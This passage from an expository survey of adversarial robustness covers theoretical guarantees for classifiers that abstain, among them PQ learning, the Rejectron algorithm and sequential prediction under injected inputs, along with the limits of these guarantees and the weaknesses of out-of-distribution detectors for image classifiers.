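| Patch | A scene | Usually the photographer | The scene's label |
| Selected photograph | The photograph itself | Whoever selected it | Everything |
| Malware | A malicious app | The attacker | The malicious function |
| Added Go stones | A recorded position | The researchers | The best move and the likely result |
| Go from an empty board | The empty board | The rules of Go | Nothing, but every move must be legal |
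| Language-model request | A refused request, or none | The attacker | Nothing in the input |

Each question affects a different part of a robustness test. The tester has a label to copy only if there is a starting input. What the attacker must preserve determines which changes to allow and whether the copied label will still be correct. Who chose the starting input determines how to combine the results. For example, a miss rate per picture suits the harasser but not the troll, who needs only one success.

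An attack that starts from a benign input may not leave the input's subject recognisable. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reversed attack like Borji's, making photographs hard for people to classify while trying to keep the model's answer. With pixel changes of up to 80 on the 0-to-255 scale, its best method kept the original answer for about 91% of the images. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's bit is 0 for both this attack and PGD, although PGD is supposed to leave the subject recognisable.

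The three questions therefore describe these attacks better than the bit alone. The distinguisher in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game can already express what an attacker must preserve, but the game doesn't record who chose the starting input. Recording this would be more useful than arguing over whether a random code or an empty board counts as a start. The tester would still need a separate way to decide whether the model made an error, which is the harder problem in Go and for language models.

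## What can be guaranteed against arbitrary inputs

A certificate covers every attack within a stated distance of one input. If attackers can submit any input, a developer would want a guarantee with no distance limit. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) explain why a classifier that must always answer can't have such a guarantee, and prove one for classifiers that may abstain.

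One obstacle is that some inputs are too far from the training data for anyone to infer their labels from it. In the earlier example on a line, the data ran from 0 to 10 and the true label was positive from 5 upward. The same data also fit a rule that labels only the numbers from 5 to 15 positive. The two rules give 20.05 different labels, and no amount of data between 0 and 10 can determine which is right.

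The other obstacle is that an attacker can repeat an error. Suppose a classifier is right about 99.99% of ordinary inputs. An attacker who finds one input it gets wrong can submit that input 10,000 times, and the error rate on that batch is 100%. Small variations between the copies would defeat a simple check for duplicates.

A norm bound mostly removes the first obstacle, because an input close to a labelled image usually has the same label. The second obstacle remains if the attacker can choose the starting image and keep reusing one on which the attack works.

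### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

A model that can abstain doesn't have to classify distant inputs. But if the developer decides in advance where it will abstain, an attacker can repeatedly exploit even one error elsewhere. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose where the model abstains only after receiving a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs. Thousands of near-copies of one input stand out in a batch, even if each looks normal on its own.

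Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the test data, which can be anything. The goal, which they call PQ learning, is that with high probability

(share of P that the model rejects) + (share of Q that the model accepts and gets wrong) ≤ ε

The first term rules out the trivial solution of rejecting everything. It refers to P because Q might consist entirely of inputs that the model should reject, so no method can guarantee accepting a fixed share of Q.

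The guarantee assumes that a fixed function f gives every input its true label, and that f belongs to a known class of classifiers. The VC dimension d of a class measures its flexibility, and is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of classifiers that label numbers inside an interval positive and all others negative has VC dimension 2. Intervals can produce all four labelings of two distinct numbers, but no interval can make the outer two of three numbers positive and the middle one negative.

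Intervals also show how abstention works. Suppose the training examples nearest the ends of the true interval are negatives at 2 and 8 and positives at 4 and 5. The interval must begin between 2 and 4 and end between 5 and 8. A model that abstains in those two gaps can label every other input correctly, whatever the attacker submits.

The problem is harder if all the training examples are negative. With 10,000 of them, the true interval could lie in any of the 10,001 gaps around and between them, and abstaining in every gap would reject practically everything. Goldwasser and colleagues' solution is to abstain only in gaps that contain more than k test inputs and answer "negative" elsewhere. With k = 100 and 10,000 test inputs, the model makes at most 100 errors, or 1%, because the true interval fits inside a single gap. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs each, so the model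 abstains in less than 1% of the gaps.

An average gap contains about 0.01% of the ordinary data, so 99 average gaps would contain about 1%. An attacker who crowds inputs into the 99 gaps with the most ordinary data could raise that share to about 5.6%. Lowering k to 10 would cut the errors to 0.1%, but the model might then have to abstain in almost 1,000 gaps.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension. It takes n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs:

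1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training input, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs. Count only test inputs that the algorithm hasn't yet rejected.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they differ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label everything that remains.

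In the example with only negative training data, h labels every number negative. If the attacker fills half the batch with copies of 3.7, and 3.7 isn't a training input, some interval around it contains no training inputs. A classifier that labels only the numbers in that interval positive agrees with h on the training data and disagrees with it on half the batch, so Rejectron rejects the numbers in the interval.

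When Rejectron stops, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the batch. The true function f is in the class and agrees with h on all the training data, so it is always a candidate in step 2, and the algorithm doesn't have to identify it. If h got more accepted inputs wrong than that, f would disagree with it on all of them, and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped.

Rejectron rejects few ordinary inputs because it never rejects a training input, and unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution. The number of rounds also matters, since each new classifier c could reject some ordinary data. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

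The attacker may know the training data, f, h and the algorithm's code, and may replace any number of test inputs with anything. The attacker can even calculate what Rejectron would reject in any given batch. The only restriction is that the attacker must submit the batch before the model determines where to abstain. The proof doesn't depend on how an input was made, so the guarantee covers grounded and ungrounded attacks equally.

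With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the model gets wrong and the share of original, unaltered test inputs that it would reject are each at most

√( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound is √(d/n), while ordinary learning, where the test data match the training data, achieves d/n. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, these are about 1.4% and 0.02%, so allowing arbitrary test inputs makes the bound about 70 times larger. With the logarithmic factors included and δ at 1%, it rises from 1.4% to 7.6%. For future inputs from the same Q, a separate theorem limits rejections to about 13% and errors to about 26%.

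Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes every learner's total is at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs, so a better algorithm could improve the constants but not the square root. If the attacker chooses the test batch directly, a small batch also limits what a learner can guarantee, however large the training set.

### An experiment with handwritten letters

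Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant called URejectron, which decides where to abstain without using labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. Developers can combine it with any separately trained classifier, including one with more than two classes, but it may reject inputs unnecessarily.

The training set had 56,000 handwritten examples of eight lowercase letters. One test set of 48,000 was half ordinary letters and half attacks. For each of the eight letters, the attacker took the first example the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 out of 256. In a second test set, capital letters replaced the attacks.

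The experiments used the simplest form of URejectron, a single round in which a second model learns to tell training inputs from test inputs. The system rejects any input this model confidently identifies as test data. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on either test set. The paper gives these results only as curves.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, an established method that learns when to abstain from the training data alone.

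| Test data | SelectiveNet rejected | Errors among accepted letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lowercase letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled capitals well but not repeated errors. The 76.78% error rate looks too high. If SelectiveNet accepted 76% of an evenly mixed set and got nearly all the ordinary letters right, its error rate couldn't exceed about 66%. The figure may come from a different mix, but either way SelectiveNet accepted most of the attacks.

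This experiment demonstrates the repetition argument more than it tests URejectron. All 24,000 attacks were near-copies of eight images, and a model trained to recognise the test data can easily learn those. The attacker also did nothing to hide them. Some real campaigns look like this, such as the one in which most of the explicit adverts were variants of a single picture.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

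Many systems have to respond to each input before they see the next. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a stream of T inputs in which an attacker can inject any number of their own. In each round:

1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input. If not, the input is a random draw from the clean distribution.
2. The model predicts one of two labels or abstains.
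3. The model learns the true label, but not whether the input was injected.

Errors count against the model in every round, while abstentions count only when the input was clean. The attacker can react to everything that has happened so far, but must decide whether to inject an input before seeing the clean one that would otherwise arrive. The attacker also can't falsify labels, which always follow a fixed function f from a known class.

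In the class of thresholds, every number above some unknown point is positive. If the model has seen a negative at 4 and a positive at 6, it abstains between them and answers everywhere else. It never makes an error, and Goel and colleagues show that it abstains on at most about 2 log T clean inputs, or roughly 20 in a stream of 10,000. An attacker gains nothing by submitting numbers between 4 and 6, because abstentions on injected inputs aren't penalized and each revealed label narrows the gap. If the model couldn't abstain, the same attacker could force an error in every round.

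Abstaining whenever there is any doubt doesn't work for most classes. If positive numbers might form two intervals, one of them rare, a model that insists on certainty may have to abstain almost everywhere. Goel and colleagues' general algorithm instead takes risks when an error would teach it a lot. It measures its remaining uncertainty by the probability that k fresh clean inputs could still have any combination of labels, given what it has learned so far. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each possible label:

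- If at least 60% would remain under both labels, it abstains. The proof shows that clean inputs rarely cause this.
- Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty. If that turns out to be wrong, the uncertainty falls by at least 40%.

The algorithm starts with k = d and moves to a smaller k whenever the uncertainty becomes very low. On average, it makes at most d² log T errors and abstains on at most 6d clean inputs, no matter how many inputs the attacker injects.

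*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) improved this to a multiple of d log T errors and an average of at most two abstentions on clean inputs. The algorithm combines the measures for every k into one weighted sum, so it no longer has to start a new count of errors at each level. For d = 2 and T = 10,000, the limit on abstentions falls from about 12 to 2, but the limit on errors rises from about 37 to 64. The improvement matters for larger d, such as d = 100, where the old limit on errors exceeds the length of the stream and the new one is about 3,200.

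Both results require the learner to know the clean distribution, which is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that the 2023 algorithm uses exact answers to questions about the distribution. Estimating those answers from data in the obvious way would take a number of samples that grows as T raised to a multiple of d.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

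A developer who doesn't know the clean distribution could try to estimate it from the stream, but the attacker can distort the estimate. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of an attacker who submits many copies of an input whose label is already known. The copies add no information about f, but they can make a simple estimate of the remaining uncertainty fall towards zero.

Edelman and Goel proved that every learner pays a price for this ignorance. Their argument is easiest to follow with T = 10,000:

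1. Divide the stream into 100 blocks of 100 inputs. Each block draws from its own pool of 100 possible inputs, exactly one of which is positive.
2. Pick one block at random. Its pool is the clean distribution, and the attacker injected all the other blocks. The learner can't tell which block is clean, because they all look alike.
3. If the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the input was clean and the abstention counts.
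4. If the learner predicts "negative", which is the safest answer until the positive input appears, the chance of an error is also about 1 in 100.

Every uncertain round therefore adds about 0.01 to the learner's loss, whatever the learner does. Enough of the T = 10,000 rounds are uncertain that the total loss is on the order of √T, or 100. This holds even for a class with d = 1, while a learner who knows the clean distribution has a loss of only a multiple of log T.

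Goel and colleagues had already come close to this limit for classes with d = 1, and gave an algorithm for rectangles. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, corrects some of their arguments about unknown distributions. It also handles randomly corrupted labels for thresholds when the distribution is known.

Two papers in February 2026 covered more classes. Edelman and Goel obtained a total of about T^(2/3) for points in a plane divided by a straight line. Earlier work had shown that without abstention, an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples can defeat any learner for this class, unless the data keep some distance from the line. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) covered every class with finite d, but its bound is weaker, at about T^(3/4), and it assumes a weaker attacker.

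That attacker is oblivious, meaning all the injected inputs and their positions are fixed before the stream begins. An example is a troll who uploads a prepared folder of pictures in a set order. PGD against a fixed model could also be part of an oblivious attack. An attacker who responds to the model's answers, such as a troll who watches which pictures get through and adjusts the next one, is adaptive.

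Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap for oblivious attackers in November. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can limit errors to about T^α and abstentions on clean inputs to about d·T^(1−α), and no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Choosing α to make the two limits equal gives about √(dT) for each, or √(d/T) per input, the same rate that Goldwasser and colleagues found for batches. For d = 2 and T = 10,000, √(dT) is about 141 before constants, but the theorem's explicit limit on errors is 895.

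The table compares these results at their balanced settings, leaving out constant factors, and logarithmic factors beside powers of T.

| Result | Clean distribution | Class | Can the attacker react? | Errors | Abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | Any finite d | Yes | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | Any finite d | Yes | d log T | At most 2 |
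| Goel and colleagues | Unknown | d = 1 | Yes | √T | √T |
| Edelman and Goel | Unknown | Straight lines in a plane | Yes | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | Any finite d | No | T^(3/4) | d²·T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | Any finite d | No | √(dT) | √(dT) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | Flat boundaries in p dimensions | Yes | √T + p⁵ | p⁵·√T |

The guarantee in the last row, where the attacker can react, is far from useful for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and 784⁵ is about 300 trillion. Ignoring constants, the limit on abstentions has no effect unless the stream is longer than that. It is still unknown whether a learner can handle reactive attackers for every class with finite d.

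These streams also require true labels for the attacker's inputs, which the bird-or-bicycle contest needed judges to provide. Blanchard and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a version that receives each label only after making a prediction, and its bounds are nearly the same. They suggest using it in processors, which can predict which way a program will branch and start work early. The correct label is available soon afterward, because running the program shows which way it branched.

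### What the guarantees leave out

A low error rate doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one success, such as a troll trying to get any one banned picture onto a website. The 7.6% limit for batches permits about 760 errors in 10,000 inputs, and even 1.4% permits 141. These guarantees do prevent an attacker from exploiting one error indefinitely. That would help the website reduce the volume of banned pictures, though an upload limit would do so more directly.

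The model may also reject much of the test data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the share it rejects is at most the share of P it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If half the test data are of a completely new kind, the model may reject that entire half. Abstaining may be right for lung scans that show a new disease, but a hospital would need enough doctors to read them.

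Rejections can also affect some groups more than others. A model allowed to reject up to 7.6% of ordinary data could reject every input from a group that makes up 5% of that data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where the training data underrepresent some groups, as in classifying people's gender from photographs. They recommend collecting more diverse data, or in some cases not using machine learning.

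The need for batches rules out some uses. A self-driving car can't wait for 10,000 road signs before deciding whether to trust its reading of the first. A website can publish pictures immediately, run the algorithm once a day and remove what it finds, but that would be too late to protect the harasser's victim.

The biggest gap is between the classes of classifiers in these theorems and large neural networks. The basic theorems assume that some classifier in the class labels every input correctly, including the attacker's. For a neural network that classifies images, this means some setting of its parameters must label every valid image correctly, and nobody knows whether such a setting exists. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider the case where the best classifier mislabels up to a fraction η of the training data and up to a fraction η of the test data. No learner can then guarantee that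 its error rate and rejection rate are both below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

Flexible classes also need far more data. Keeping √(d/n) at 1.4% takes 5,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs for each unit of d. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters. If d were a million, the developer would need 5 billion labelled examples.

Step 2 of Rejectron has to find the best classifier in the class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined whether a less ambitious goal would be easier, in which the learner can reject the entire test batch if the data seem to have changed, instead of judging each input separately.

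A learner that can only reject whole batches is, in general, no easier to build than one that judges each input separately. Klivans and colleagues show how to turn the first into the second. The batch learner rejects only when it detects a difference between the training and test data. The construction uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects the regions that contain mostly test data.

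Without assumptions about the training distribution, both goals are hard even for flat boundaries. An efficient method for either would also solve a problem about learning logical formulas that, as of May 2026, had been open for decades. Klivans and colleagues found, however, that a learner can learn flat boundaries efficiently if it can get the true label of any input it chooses before seeing the test data. For images, someone would have to label pictures that the learner generated.

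### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Developers often add a detector to a finished classifier. The detector computes a score from the classifier's internal values or outputs and flags an input as unfamiliar if the score falls below a threshold. Because the detector scores each input separately by a fixed rule, an attacker who finds one input that passes it and fools the classifier can use that input again.

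Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors against PGD and similar attacks in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*. Many of these detectors had done very well in their developers' tests, which mostly used natural inputs, such as photographs of textures or of species missing from the training data. Lorenz and colleagues rated none of the 16 as robust to attack and two as partly robust.

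These attacks targeted the classifier, so the detectors failed against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. The attacks were also grounded, and a slightly altered picture of a panda still shows something familiar, so the results don't show how the detectors would handle pictures generated from nothing. But Lorenz and colleagues cite research in which slight changes to unfamiliar inputs made many detectors accept those inputs. An attacker could make the same kind of change to a generated picture.

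Screening with a general-purpose AI model seems to have similar limits. In the 2025 study by Fazlija and colleagues, GPT-4o missed most images from the subtlest attack, even though that attack didn't target GPT-4o.

URejectron has the advantage of seeing the whole batch, but it has also failed with neural networks. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) describes a test on batches of half clean and half adversarial images. A standard optimisation attack produced images that looked very similar to clean ones, got past URejectron and caused large errors. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem assumes a class of limited flexibility and an exact search for the classifiers that disagree most. The test result doesn't contradict the theorem, because a neural network trained to separate clean images from adversarial ones meets neither assumption.

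An attacker can also target the abstention rule directly. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) describes such an attack on Goldwasser and colleagues' implementation, which rejects any input that a second network identifies as test data. The attack changes an image to increase both the classifier's loss on the true label and the second network's loss on the label "test data". If it succeeds, the classifier mislabels the image and the second network labels it training data, so the system accepts it. The attack could start from a photograph or a generated image.
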